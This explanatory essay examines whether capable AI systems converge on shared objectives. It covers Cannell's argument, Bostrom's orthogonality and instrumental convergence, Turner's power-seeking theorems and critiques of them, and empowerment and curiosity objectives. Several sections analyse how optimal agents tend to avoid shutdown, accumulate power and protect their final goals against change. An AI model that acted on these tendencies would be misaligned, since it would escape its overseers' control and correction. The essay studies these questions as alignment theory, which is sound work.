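# Whether highly intelligent systems share the same primary objectives regardless of architecture

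## What the claim says and what it depends on

In machine learning, programs acquire abilities from examples or experience. Most such programs today are neural networks, which consist of many simple units joined by connections that carry adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the network does its task well. Brains also learn by changing the strength of connections, which raises the question of how similar two learners with different architectures become. For very capable systems, this question matters for safety because if they all pursue much the same things, people can say something useful about how one will behave before anyone builds it.

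In 2022, Jacob Cannell, a programmer who writes about neuroscience and AI safety, argued that highly intelligent systems largely share the same primary objectives whatever their architecture. He attributed their differences mostly to the data they learn from.

### Objective, architecture and data

The training objective is the quantity that the learning process adjusts the system to improve. For example, a language model, which is a network that continues text, might receive "the cat sat on the" and give the word "mat" a probability of 0.10. The training text continues with "mat", so the learning process shifts the weights slightly, and on the next pass the model gives "mat" a probability of 0.12. The objective in this case is to make the actual next word as probable as possible over the whole text.

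A learning system's architecture is its fixed plan, which sets the kinds of layers, their connections, and how the system stores and reads past input. Every architecture has an architectural prior, a tendency that exists before training to learn some solutions more readily than others. For example, a convolutional network, a common design for image recognition, applies the same small filter at every position in a picture, so what it learns about edges in the top left corner also works at the bottom right. It therefore readily learns to spot a cat anywhere in the frame but has a harder time with tasks where absolute position matters.

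Training data is everything the system learns from. If two copies of a language model have the same objective, but one learns from Finnish newspapers and the other from English ones, the first will write Finnish and the second English.

### Cannell's argument

Cannell made his case in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022). The post is mainly a safety proposal. Cannell wants developers to raise artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly the breadth of human ability) inside simulated worlds, and to watch how it treats other agents there before they release anything. The argument about objectives takes up only a few sentences in the middle. Laid out as premises, it runs:

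1. What a general learning system becomes depends on its objective, its architectural prior and its training data.
2. Highly intelligent systems have "largely convergent primary objectives".
3. The architectural prior constrains a system only weakly, because learning itself searches over wiring.
4. Architectures converge anyway, since evolution and engineers face the same physical limits on computation.

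Differences between systems therefore come mostly from their data. Cannell adds that AGI will learn from human language and culture, so its mind will be familiar to us. He concludes that developers who want to control the risk should control what the system experiences, which is why he wants the simulated worlds.

This argument by elimination works only if the list is complete and the eliminated items have small effects. The obvious omission is the learning algorithm, the rule that turns an error into a change of weights, which Cannell presumably leaves out because he takes AGI to be a universal learner from the start. The size of the effects is the harder problem, because "largely convergent" is a matter of degree and a small difference in objective can matter more than a large difference in data. Cannell's own example is an agent that seeks power for itself and one that seeks power for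 others. The two could have nearly identical machinery and experience, and his whole proposal is about how to get the altruistic one.

In the footnotes, Cannell narrows the claim to convergence "in essence, not details". He expects AGI to manage well enough without most human emotions and without the roughly one hundred inborn reactions known in people. The essence consists of self-directed learning, empowerment or curiosity, and alignment, by which he means how far an agent steers the world as others would want. Alignment fits oddly on that list, because elsewhere in the post he calls empowerment alone "obviously unaligned and unsafe" and spends pages on how to make up for what it lacks. So designers must add at least one part of the "essence", and nothing in the argument shows that intelligence produces it.

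Empowerment is, roughly, an agent's capacity to influence its own future, which researchers measure as the information its actions can carry into its later observations. Cannell uses the word more broadly, for any high-level objective that improves an agent's long-term control, and he explicitly includes curiosity, in the sense of improving one's model of the world. This broader usage makes the premise easier to satisfy but less informative. For example, if a door may lock behind whoever goes through it, a curious agent has a reason to go in and look, while an agent that guards its future options has a reason to stay out. On Cannell's usage, the two agents share a primary objective even though they act in opposite ways.

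His grounds for the premise are also mixed. One is that with a long enough planning horizon, the best early steps towards very different goals are the same. Another is that strong intelligence requires self-improvement, which requires empowerment as a "bootstrapping goal", something that drives learning before more specific goals can. The third is that our own aim of building aligned intelligence mostly settles the objective in advance. This last ground concerns what designers will choose, and it would hold even if intelligence itself favoured no objective.

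The premise about architecture concerns the brain-like AGI Cannell expects and does not automatically cover every network. His technical reason for it is that a large network with sparse, changeable connections can learn to encode any circuit, but he credits the brain, and the child's brain above all, with more of this flexibility than the deep learning systems of 2022 had. In the same post, he treats architecture as very important to what a system can do. He explains that simple recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back in at each step, stalled because they lacked enough short-term and medium-term memory. He also thought it unlikely that the transformer, which uses attention to look back at stored entries for earlier inputs, would reach AGI in its 2022 form, because it has so little recurrence.

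These passages fit together only if there is a threshold below which architecture severely limits a system and above which it hardly matters. Cannell (2023) says roughly this in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*. He writes that once the prior is "flexible enough", with transformers as the current example, and the learning process converges properly, the amount of intelligence depends on how much computation goes into training. The idea of a threshold is reasonable, but "flexible enough" has to be defined independently of the results. If it just means whatever turned out to work, no experiment could count against the premise.

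Parts of the argument date from a 2015 essay in which Cannell described the brain as a universal learning machine, against the view that evolution built the mind out of many specialised innate mechanisms. On his account, people learn all their significant mental algorithms and are born with only the learning and reward machinery, a rough initial architecture and a small library of simple circuits. He already held that what such a machine becomes depends on its data, so that images make it a visual system and speech makes it a speech recogniser. He also conceded that practical learning needs a little prior knowledge. However, his 2015 definition left the initial utility function, the machine's measure of what is good, for somebody to specify. The 2022 argument instead includes the premise that all highly intelligent systems will have roughly the same utility function. The new part of the argument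 depends mostly on that premise.

### Three meanings of "primary objective"

"Primary objective" can refer to a training objective, as defined earlier, or to one of the agent's own goals, which may be final or instrumental. A final goal is one a trained agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps with something else, as money helps with most projects.

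A test that Cannell proposes shows how agents with the same training objective and instrumental goals can still have different final goals. At the end of a simulated world, the winning agent has great magical powers and must choose how to use them. It can bring all the other agents back to life, empower them permanently and die in the process, or it can keep permanent power over the world at their expense. Suppose two agents grow up in separate copies of this world under the same training objective. Each spends its life gathering skills, allies and magic, and an observer could hardly tell them apart until the last scene, when one revives the others and dies while the other keeps power. Their different final goals stayed hidden for as long as power was useful to both. Cannell keeps the human judges' scores out of the agents' training, so the shared objective doesn't directly settle that last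 choice.

Each meaning turns the premise into a different prediction.

If the claim is about training objectives, then engineers building capable systems, and evolution before them, should keep arriving at a small family of objectives, such as predicting input, earning reward and satisfying curiosity. A system that became highly capable under a quite different objective would count against the claim. Such evidence would not show what the finished system pursues.

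If the claim is about instrumental goals, agents with different final goals should behave alike while they accumulate knowledge and resources, then diverge once they start to use them. The similarity should be strongest among agents that plan far ahead and weak among those with short tasks.

The claim makes its strongest prediction if "primary objectives" means final goals. Differences in what agents ultimately want should then shrink as their ability grows, and should stay small even when an agent already has every means it needs. Developers would find it increasingly hard to give a capable system an unusual goal. This is the only reading on which convergence would help anyone predict what a very powerful system ultimately does.

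Cannell does not keep training objectives, instrumental goals and final goals apart. For example, he calls predicting sensory input a "convergent instrumental goal" of two image networks, but it is the training objective that engineers gave them. A network that predicts video frames need not have any goals of its own. Still, his arguments bear mostly on instrumental goals and on the objectives that drive early learning, and his proposal assumes that final goals can differ, since there would be no reason to test more than one agent if every sufficiently intelligent agent made the same choice at the end of the world. He even suggests that a purely selfish, unaligned design is simpler than an altruistic one and perhaps a stronger attractor among possible minds.

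### The opposing positions

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, sorts opinion on this question into two schools. The "Giant Universe" school holds that the space of possible AGI algorithms is vast, and that every human mind that has ever existed occupies a tiny speck of it. Byrnes associates this view with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for predicting that advanced AI will probably destroy humanity. The "Unique Solution" school, which includes Cannell, holds that learning, planning, reasoning and inventing are parts of one problem, which may have only one natural, practical solution. AGI would then resemble the brain, because the brain is an instance of that solution.

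Byrnes mostly sides with Cannell on this, but for different reasons. Some problems do seem to have natural solutions. Mathematicians discovered the fast Fourier transform, a quick way of splitting a signal into frequencies, more or less independently several times. AI researchers have arguably also reinvented learning methods that had already evolved in brains, though Byrnes admits that this evidence is weaker than it looks because many features of deep learning came from neuroscience. Cannell argues that brains already compute about as efficiently as physics allows, so efficient designs must look like them. Byrnes does not see why a very different algorithm could not reach the same limits, and the 2022 post has no real answer to that objection.

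Byrnes draws a distinction that matters more for the premise about objectives, between a learning algorithm and the trained model it produces. His view is close to "Unique Solution" for algorithms and to "Giant Universe" for trained models. He argues that running one brain-like algorithm with a thousand different reward functions can produce a thousand wildly different sets of desires, even if the resulting models all act alike for a while for instrumental reasons. People can also write reward functions unlike those of any animal, such as a reward for making paperclips. Cannell's premises about architecture concern the algorithm, where he and Byrnes largely agree. Those premises don't constrain the reward function, which people supply to the algorithm.

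Yudkowsky wrote that two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. Cannell replied in a 2023 post that the width of the space of possible minds is irrelevant, because training a language model on the internet partially distills human minds. In distillation, engineers train one network on the inputs and outputs of others until it imitates them. Cannell points to models that write poems but struggle to multiply, and that respond to flattery, as people do. Quintin Pope, another critic of Yudkowsky, holds a similar view. According to a summary posted under *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope expects AI systems to occupy a small part of the space of possible minds, partly because they learn mostly from text that humans wrote.

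Distillation is a good reason to expect human-like habits in language models, but a poor reason to believe that intelligence produces shared objectives, because all the resemblance comes from the data. A system that learned a game only by playing against itself would have none of this resemblance. Distillation therefore supports Cannell's conclusion about data without the premise about objectives, but only for systems that learn from people. Cannell says that it does not strongly imply aligned AGI by default.

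The best-known opposing position is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with more or less any final goal. His examples are an AI that only wants to count the grains of sand on Boracay, one that calculates digits of pi forever, and one that maximises paperclips. He uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, which is skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. The thesis depends in large part on this definition, since skill at reaching goals does not by itself determine which goals a system has. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complex motives, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

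Orthogonality contradicts only one of the three readings of Cannell's claim, the one about final goals, and that assumes "necessarily" in Cannell's sentence has its normal meaning. In the same paper, Bostrom argues for instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with many different final goals share some instrumental goals, such as their own survival. Cannell builds on this idea, but one of Bostrom's examples is awkward for Cannell. An agent has a reason to protect its current final goals from change, because it is more likely to achieve them if it keeps them. Cannell's agents start out selfish and are supposed to become altruistic as they mature, and by then they may be capable enough to resist the change.

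Orthogonality is also a thesis about what is possible. Bostrom notes in a footnote that most combinations of goal and intelligence are logically possible, which does not make it easy to build a superintelligence with a chosen goal. A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that the possibility of a goal does not show that all goals are equally likely, or that AGI will have goals at all. Cannell can therefore accept the thesis and argue only about the systems that people will actually build. Armstrong's *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* makes that position harder to defend. He argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe, and that if humans can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with an extremely broad spectrum of goals. This does not show that they will, and evidence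 on that question has to come from real training runs.

*Blog post review* (2022), the Bayesian Investor blog's independent review of Cannell's post, takes a position between the two camps. The reviewer accepts that the desire for more future influence is instrumentally convergent "for a broad class of human-like agents", and is willing to believe that empowerment captures more than 95% of human activity. But the reviewer thinks Cannell goes too far in expecting AIs to resemble people, citing his worry that simulated agents might invent religions with a last judgement and behave well only out of fear of it. Cannell's claim is about all highly intelligent systems, and a result that holds for human-like ones establishes this only if he has already shown that the rest will be human-like too.

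## Why different final goals can call for the same intermediate goals

Cannell supports his premise about objectives mainly with instrumental convergence, which the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had set out in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), four years before Bostrom's paper. Suppose an agent is good at choosing means, but nobody knows what it ultimately wants. It might want to fetch coffee or make paperclips. It can't do either once someone has switched it off, so either goal gives it a reason to stay running. Money, materials, information, better reasoning and keeping several options open would also help with either task. Bostrom inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such things.

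Most of these intermediate goals are forms of power, if "power" means the ability to get whatever one wants. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) therefore treats the thesis largely as the claim that most possible final goals make it rational to seek power.

Cannell makes a stronger claim than Bostrom, who claimed only that several separate means help with a wide range of goals. In a footnote to *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, Cannell writes that as the planning horizon grows towards infinity, a single path becomes best for "all relevant utility functions", namely the one that maximises the agent's ability to steer the long-term future.

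The usual way to express a planning horizon is a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At a discount factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value, and at 0.99 it counts for about 90%. Cannell's infinite horizon corresponds to a discount factor approaching 1.

### One route to several destinations

A small example shows the effect of a longer horizon. An agent stands at a junction with two possible moves. One leads straight to an end state, where the agent stays for good and receives the same reward at every step. The other leads to a hub that gives no reward, but from there the agent can move to any of three other end states in the next step. The reward at each of the four end states is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Each set of four draws represents an agent with a different final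 goal.

Write γ for the discount factor, a for the reward at the single end state, and m for the best of the three rewards beyond the hub. The two moves are then worth:

- direct: γa + γ²a + γ³a + … = γa / (1 − γ)
- through the hub: γ²m + γ³m + … = γ²m / (1 − γ)

The hub is the better move whenever γm is greater than a. Since a is uniform between 0 and 1, it falls below a given γm with probability γm. The best of three uniform draws, m, averages 3/4, so the hub is the better move with probability 0.75γ overall.

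| Discount factor | Agents that choose the hub | Agents at the single end state | Agents at each end state beyond the hub | Chance that two random agents finish in the same place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 12.5% | 44% |
| 0.9 | 67.5% | 32.5% | 22.5% | 26% |
| approaching 1 | 75% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

As the agents become more patient, more of them go to the hub, but they also spread out more evenly over the four end states. At a discount factor of 0.5, most of them go to the nearest end state because they discount later rewards heavily. Very patient agents go to whichever end state best satisfies their own goal, which varies from agent to agent.

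Cannell's "all" depends on the number of options as well as the horizon. However patient the agents are, a quarter of them want the single end state most and have no reason to visit the hub. With n end states beyond the hub, the probability that an agent goes through it becomes γn/(n + 1), so with 99 of them nearly 99% of very patient agents do. The real world presumably has very many options, which helps Cannell's case. However, having more options also makes agents less likely to share a destination. With 99 end states beyond the hub, two agents who go through it would finish in the same place only 1% of the time.

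### What the theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They wanted to settle whether worries about power-seeking AI merely project human instincts onto machines. They used the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states, each action leads to new states with fixed probabilities, and a reward function assigns each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most discounted reward possible. The researchers modeled highly intelligent agents as following optimal policies.

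They define the POWER of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve a goal from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average over reward functions R of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the maximum discounted reward the agent can get under R starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over the reward for the state it starts in, and the factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. In the example above, the hub has a POWER of 3/4, the average value of the highest of three draws, and the single end state has a POWER of 1/2. Both values are the same at every discount factor.

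At a discount factor of 0.5, though, only 37.5% of the agents go to the hub, so a state with more POWER is not always the best choice for most goals. Turner and colleagues give their own example, in which this is true even for agents with unlimited patience. One move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and the other to a state with 2/3, yet the second is optimal for two-thirds of goals, because for them the more powerful state is a detour. This can happen because POWER depends on a state's average value, so a few goals with large gains can raise it even when too few goals gain anything for most agents to choose that state.

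The main theorem therefore concerns which choices are optimal, and it defines "most" by rearranging the numbers in any reward function among the states in every possible way. An option is better for most goals if it is the better choice in at least as many of these rearrangements as the alternative is. For example, if the four end states have rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, there are 24 ways to assign these numbers. A very patient agent goes to the state with the 0.9 reward, which lies beyond the hub in 18 of the assignments and is the single end state in the other 6.

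The theorem generalises this count. It compares two sets of long-run positions that an agent can reach, such as end states or loops. Suppose that swapping labels between states turns the smaller set into part of the larger, and that neither set overlaps with the agent's other long-run options. Then at least as many rearrangements lead an optimal agent into the larger set as into the smaller. Shutdown is a single end state, and a working agent can usually reach many others, so most goals give it a reason to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid the ghosts, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

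This version of the theorem applies only at a discount factor of exactly 1, where the agent maximises average reward and delays don't matter. Another result in the paper covers every discount factor but requires the copy to match step by step, including the timing. The hub example fails this condition because the agent reaches the hub's end states one step late. If the four rewards are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 and the discount factor is 0.5, the hub isn't worthwhile under any arrangement, because the extra step reduces even the highest reward to 0.45, which is below the lowest. The strongest mathematical support for Cannell's claim therefore applies only in his limit. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents with discount factors near 1 also tend to accumulate resources, but they don't prove it.

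The shutdown result is a special case of a corollary that matters more for the question of shared objectives. For any particular end state, most goals lead an optimal agent to finish somewhere else, as long as it could reach alternatives. This applies to a world full of paperclips as much as to shutdown. So the mathematics that predicts common behaviour along the way also predicts that the agents won't all finish in the same state.

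Turner and colleagues avoid assuming a particular probability distribution over goals by counting rearrangements, but the count treats every rearrangement as equally important. They acknowledge that some are more likely in practice, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They also assume that the agent is optimal and can see the full state of its environment. They point out that assuming optimality sometimes gives odd results. For example, a person at a lottery counter has a great deal of POWER under the formal definition because some policy picks the winning ticket, even though nobody knows how to follow that policy.

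### Agents that are not optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement of optimality. It considers any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. The procedure is retargetable from outcomes A to outcomes B if one fixed way of rearranging settings turns every setting that makes it choose A into one that makes it choose B. If n such rearrangements exist and never produce the same setting twice, then at least n times as many rearranged settings favour B as favour A. For a very patient agent in the hub example, n is 3, because swapping the reward at the single end state with the reward at any of the other three changes the agent's choice. This gives the 3 to 1 split calculated earlier.

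A decision procedure doesn't have to be intelligent to tend toward survival. In a simplified Pac-Man, the game can end with death, a cherry or an apple. A rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only on a 1 counts as retargetable, as does a rule that picks one of the three endings at random, but a rule that always chooses death does not. The tendency to survive arises because there are two ways to survive and one way to die, and the procedure lets this difference affect the choice.

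An agent's behavior depends on what its settings attach value to. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player starts with five possible actions. Suppose that every action except climbing down the ladder is fatal. If the agent's settings attach value to the actions themselves, it will usually choose one of the four fatal actions and die. If they attach value to later situations in the game, it will usually climb down, because nearly all of those situations require it to be alive. The same theorem predicts both outcomes, and the mathematics doesn't determine which case a trained system resembles.

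Turner and Tadepalli expect better learning algorithms to be more retargetable. DQN, an early deep learning method for games, never learned to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so changing the rewards outside that room could not affect its behaviour. Go-Explore, which remembers promising places and returns to them, explores much further and can therefore pursue many more targets. If this holds in general, more capable systems should show more instrumental convergence, as Cannell expects, but the reason would be that they can pursue a wider range of final goals. The theorem is informative only when different settings lead an agent to different outcomes, so it would be uninformative if every intelligent agent had the same final goal whatever its settings.

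Turner also came to doubt that the results apply directly to trained systems. A footnote in the 2022 paper cites his essay from the same year, *Reward is not the optimization target*, which argues that a network trained by reinforcement learning does not necessarily try to maximise its reward. Reward determines how the weights change during training, but in new situations the resulting tendencies may have little to do with getting reward. If so, counting reward functions does not count the goals that agents end up with. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that the two are connected because different rewards would train different internal goals into an agent, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. Without that connection, the theorem describes how a training procedure responds to different settings and shows much less about any particular agent.

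### Objections from philosophers

Philosophers have questioned both the theorems and the informal argument behind them. David Thorstad criticised the theorems in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), and J. Dmitri Gallow examined the wider thesis in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). According to Tarsney, Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but does not include power-seeking among them. Tarsney also calls both critiques mainly negative, finding too little support for convergent power-seeking without trying to show that it is false.

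Thorstad (2026) develops his objection further in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, where he points out that Bostrom's definition combines the claim that certain things would help an agent achieve its goals with the claim that agents will pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Agents can also pursue the same thing to different degrees. Many people want a salary, but few would rob a bank, and hardly anyone seeks to rule the world. The argument for catastrophe requires the further claim that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

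The hub example can be used to measure the effect of such scruples. Suppose the route through the hub harms somebody, and every agent counts the harm as a loss of 0.5 at each later step. A very patient agent now takes the hub only if m − 0.5 is greater than a, which lowers the share that takes it from 75% to about 27%. With a loss of 0.2 the share would be 55%, and with a loss of 1 it would be zero. The hub is still useful to the agents because the options beyond it are as good as before, but at a loss of 0.5 most of them don't think this justifies the harm.

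A defender of the theorems can reply that scruples are part of an agent's final goal. If an agent dislikes robbery, its reward function assigns a low value to states in which it has robbed someone, and the theorems already allow for such functions. This is mathematically correct, but the theorems count rearrangements of a reward function, and if each one has the same weight, an agent is as likely to love bank robbery as to hate it. Engineers who train systems on human text and human feedback do not choose among goals in that way. Anyone applying the theorems has to assume something about which goals are likely, and Thorstad's example challenges that assumption without refuting the proofs.

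Thorstad's evidence that capable systems will have the right scruples is weaker. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would do this, and it refused on sensible moral grounds. A model's answer in a conversation, with nothing at stake, is weak evidence of how an agent would act over a long task. If GPT-4o does have these scruples, it got them from its training on human text and judgements. This fits Cannell's view that data shapes the mind. But it also counts against his claim about the path, because an AI that learned human scruples would have reasons to avoid some of the steps that maximise control.

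Tarsney defends a limited version of the thesis. He criticises the earlier theorems for making specific assumptions about the agent's environment and about its goals, which usually have to be sums of discounted rewards over time. His own model uses decision trees with a finite number of outcomes, which an agent's goal can rank in any way. He represents ignorance about the goal with a probability distribution that treats all outcomes alike and rules out no ranking. He still assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of its possible outcomes, though he doubts the common argument that all highly optimised agents must do so. Within this model he shows that power is a convergent instrumental goal in several senses, some stronger than others.

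He also proves that this does not always help with prediction, because some pairs of options cannot be ranked by power without some knowledge of the agent's goals. In a small example with five possible outcomes, a cautious option leads to the first outcome for certain. A gamble gives the agent a free choice between the second and third outcomes half of the time, and otherwise leads to the fourth or fifth with equal probability. In one population, each agent strongly wants one outcome, equally likely to be any of the five, and hardly cares about the rest. Four out of five of these agents prefer the gamble, since it is the only option with any chance of what they want. In another population, each agent dreads one outcome, again equally likely to be any of the five, and likes the others about equally. Agents that dread the fourth or fifth outcome choose caution, and those that dread the first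 choose the gamble. Those that dread the second or third can avoid it either way, so small preferences decide and they split evenly. Overall, 60% of this second population choose caution, so the two populations reach opposite majorities even though neither favours any outcome in advance.

An agent's behaviour is easier to predict when it has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, because an option that lets it bring about any outcome it likes is at least as good as every alternative, whatever its goal. This situation is closest to the one Cannell describes, and his "all" is almost true here. But once the agent can have anything, it will choose whatever it values most, so its final goal entirely determines the result. If nobody knows that goal, the agent's behaviour is easiest to predict just before it gets such power and hardest to predict afterwards.

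### From shared means to shared ends

Cannell has conceded that convergence covers only the long-term part of a goal. He thinks empowerment is a good proxy for what an agent wants beyond some reasonable cutoff in time, but not for what it wants before then. For example, a person who buys an expensive meal and eats it alone at home gives up a little future influence for immediate pleasure. An agent that cared only about the person's power would tell them to keep the money. Cannell thinks many apparent counterexamples involve exchanging one kind of power for another, as when someone gains social standing by spending money on an evening with friends, but he accepts that some do not.

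The concession matters more than the meal example suggests, because every final goal requires the agent to use its power at some point, and by then the goal has become short-term. Suppose an agent's resources grow by 5% for every step it leaves them alone, and that twice the resources are worth twice as much to it. Waiting one more step multiplies the value of spending by 1.05γ, where γ is the agent's discount factor, so any agent with γ above about 0.952 does better to wait. If the growth never stops, such an agent waits forever and gets nothing it wanted. If the growth stops after a thousand steps, all the patient agents save until then and each buys something different. Cannell himself writes in the 2022 post that agents driven only by empowerment would pile up food, wealth and power and rarely invest them in having children.

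He argues that discounting comes from uncertainty about the future, so agents that foresee and control more will discount less, which would shrink the short-term part. That is plausible for discounting caused by uncertainty, but agents can also prefer rewards simply because they come earlier, and in reinforcement learning the engineer usually sets the discount factor by hand. Even if greater intelligence made every agent more patient, in the hub example this would only spread the agents more evenly over their destinations.

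Instrumental convergence also gives agents a reason to keep their different final goals, because protecting one's own final goals is one of the shared instrumental goals. If a paperclip maximiser and a paperclip minimiser both succeed at this, their goals will stay opposed indefinitely. Sharing an instrumental goal can also bring agents into conflict, as when both want the same steel mill. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others in their environment, but note that they have no formal account of when this happens.

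Training might still turn a means into an end. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It came to value collecting keys as well as opening chests, and in places with plenty of keys it gathered them and ignored the chests. Keys were useful only for opening chests, but the training hadn't taught the agent that. An agent trained on thousands of varied tasks, in which money, information and freedom of action nearly always helped, might similarly come to want those things for their own sake. Many such agents could then share a final goal, as Cannell's premise requires. The experiment supports him only partly, because the agent was very simple and learned to value a means particular to its own game. Thorstad expects such mistakes to become rarer as training grows broader, but broader training would also make general means such as money and information useful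 more often, so it isn't clear which effect would be larger.

Evolution is the example Cannell relies on most. A newborn animal cannot learn from reproductive success, because that is years away. Cannell argues that evolution gave brains a drive towards empowerment, because the early steps to reproduction are much the same as the early steps to most other distant goals. If he is right, a useful means became one of the animal's own goals. But evolution had to build that drive in, and by Cannell's account it also had to add lust, fear, anger and love, because an animal that wanted only empowerment would rarely have left descendants.

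## Empowerment, curiosity and prediction as objectives built into a learner

Engineers sometimes build a general drive into an agent because the reward that matters may come too rarely for the agent to learn from it, which is also the reason Cannell gives for evolution. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts itself to make the rewarded ones more likely. Suppose a robot gets a reward only after 20 correct moves in a row, with five possible moves at each step. That makes 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, possible sequences. A robot that moves at random will almost certainly never earn the reward, and while every attempt scores zero, it can't tell a good attempt from a bad one.

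One remedy is to add an objective that gives feedback at every step and doesn't depend on the task. Empowerment, curiosity and prediction are the candidates relevant to Cannell's premise. If capable learners need one of them, that would support his premise as a claim about training objectives, but not yet as a claim about final goals.

### Counting an agent's options

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), looked for an objective that would suit any animal or robot. They noticed that a high-ranking chimpanzee has more choice of mates, a person with money can do more, and players of board games such as Othello try to keep many moves available. Their rule of thumb is that an agent that doesn't know what to do should keep its options open.

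They measured this with mutual information, a quantity from communication theory. It is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces an observer's uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose a box has a lamp and two buttons, one that always turns the lamp on and one that always turns it off. Anyone who sees the lamp knows which button the agent pressed, so the mutual information is 1 bit if the agent uses both buttons equally often. If the lamp shows the wrong result one time in ten, the mutual information falls to about 0.53 bits, and if the lamp flickers at random, it falls to zero.

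Empowerment is the most mutual information the agent could achieve by choosing how often to use each sequence of actions:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Here A is a sequence of n actions, p(a) is the probability with which the agent chooses each sequence, S is what the agent observes after the last action, and I is the mutual information between A and S. Later researchers often use the state of the world for S instead. Communication engineers call the maximum of I over p(a) the channel capacity. Because empowerment is this maximum, it depends on what the agent could do, not on what it actually does. If an agent always presses the same button, the mutual information between its actions and the lamp is zero, but its empowerment is still 1 bit because it could press the other button.

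The calculation is simple when every sequence of actions has one certain result. Empowerment is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. On a large open grid where the agent can move to any of the four adjacent cells or stay put, two steps are enough to reach 13 cells, which gives 3.70 bits. From a corner the agent can reach only 6 cells, which gives 2.58 bits. Empowerment rises with every step on the way out:

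| Position | Cells within two steps | Two-step empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Corner | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| One cell along the wall | 8 | 3.00 bits |
| One cell out from each wall | 11 | 3.46 bits |
| Two cells from one wall, one from the other | 12 | 3.58 bits |
| Two cells from each wall | 13 | 3.70 bits |

An agent that always moves to the adjacent cell with the highest empowerment goes through these positions in order and never returns to the corner. If its task is to press a button in the corner, it walks away from the button, because the formula doesn't include the task.

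A designer can add the two objectives together, but has to choose how many points a bit of empowerment is worth, because intelligence doesn't determine this. Suppose the button gives the agent 1 point for every step it spends in the corner, and standing there lowers its empowerment by 1.12 bits. A patient agent then stays at the button if a bit is worth less than about 0.9 points, and leaves if it is worth more.

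Empowerment is most useful before the agent knows its task. On a five-by-five grid, the average distance to the other cells is 2.5 steps from the centre and 4.2 from a corner, so an agent that waits in the centre will usually get to a new task sooner. Klyubin and colleagues found a similar pattern in a maze with 100 cells, where the highly empowered cells tended to be close to the rest of the maze. In ten moves, an agent could reach about 85 cells from the most empowered cell and about 23 from the least empowered.

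They also calculated five-step empowerment on open ground around a single box. Without the box, the agent had 5.93 bits everywhere. A fixed box reduced this to as little as 5.86 bits nearby because it blocked some routes. A box that the agent could push raised it to as much as 7.79 bits because the agent could also choose where the box ended up. That gain disappeared if the agent couldn't see the box. Much of the formula's appeal is that it handled all of these cases unchanged. However, the researchers calculated these values from complete knowledge of the grid, so no agent had to learn how its world worked.

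### Curiosity

An agent that does have to learn can't calculate its empowerment at first, since it doesn't know what its actions lead to. Curiosity objectives reward the learning itself. In one version the reward is surprise, meaning the size of the error in the agent's prediction of its next observation. In another version the reward is improvement, meaning how much that error has fallen with practice. The two versions and empowerment can rate the same object very differently:

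| Object | Empowerment | Reward for surprise | Reward for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight piano keys the agent already knows | 3 bits | None | None |
| Eight piano keys it has never tried | 3 bits, though it can't know this yet | High, then fading | High, then fading |
| A film it can replay but not change | None | High, then fading | High, then fading |
| A screen of random static | None | High forever | None |

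An agent rewarded for surprise can watch television static forever, because it can never learn to predict the random dots. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. Rewarding improvement in prediction avoids the problem in principle, but the agent has to watch for a while before it can tell static from something difficult that it could learn. Rewarding empowerment also avoids it, because the agent's actions have no predictable effect on the dots.

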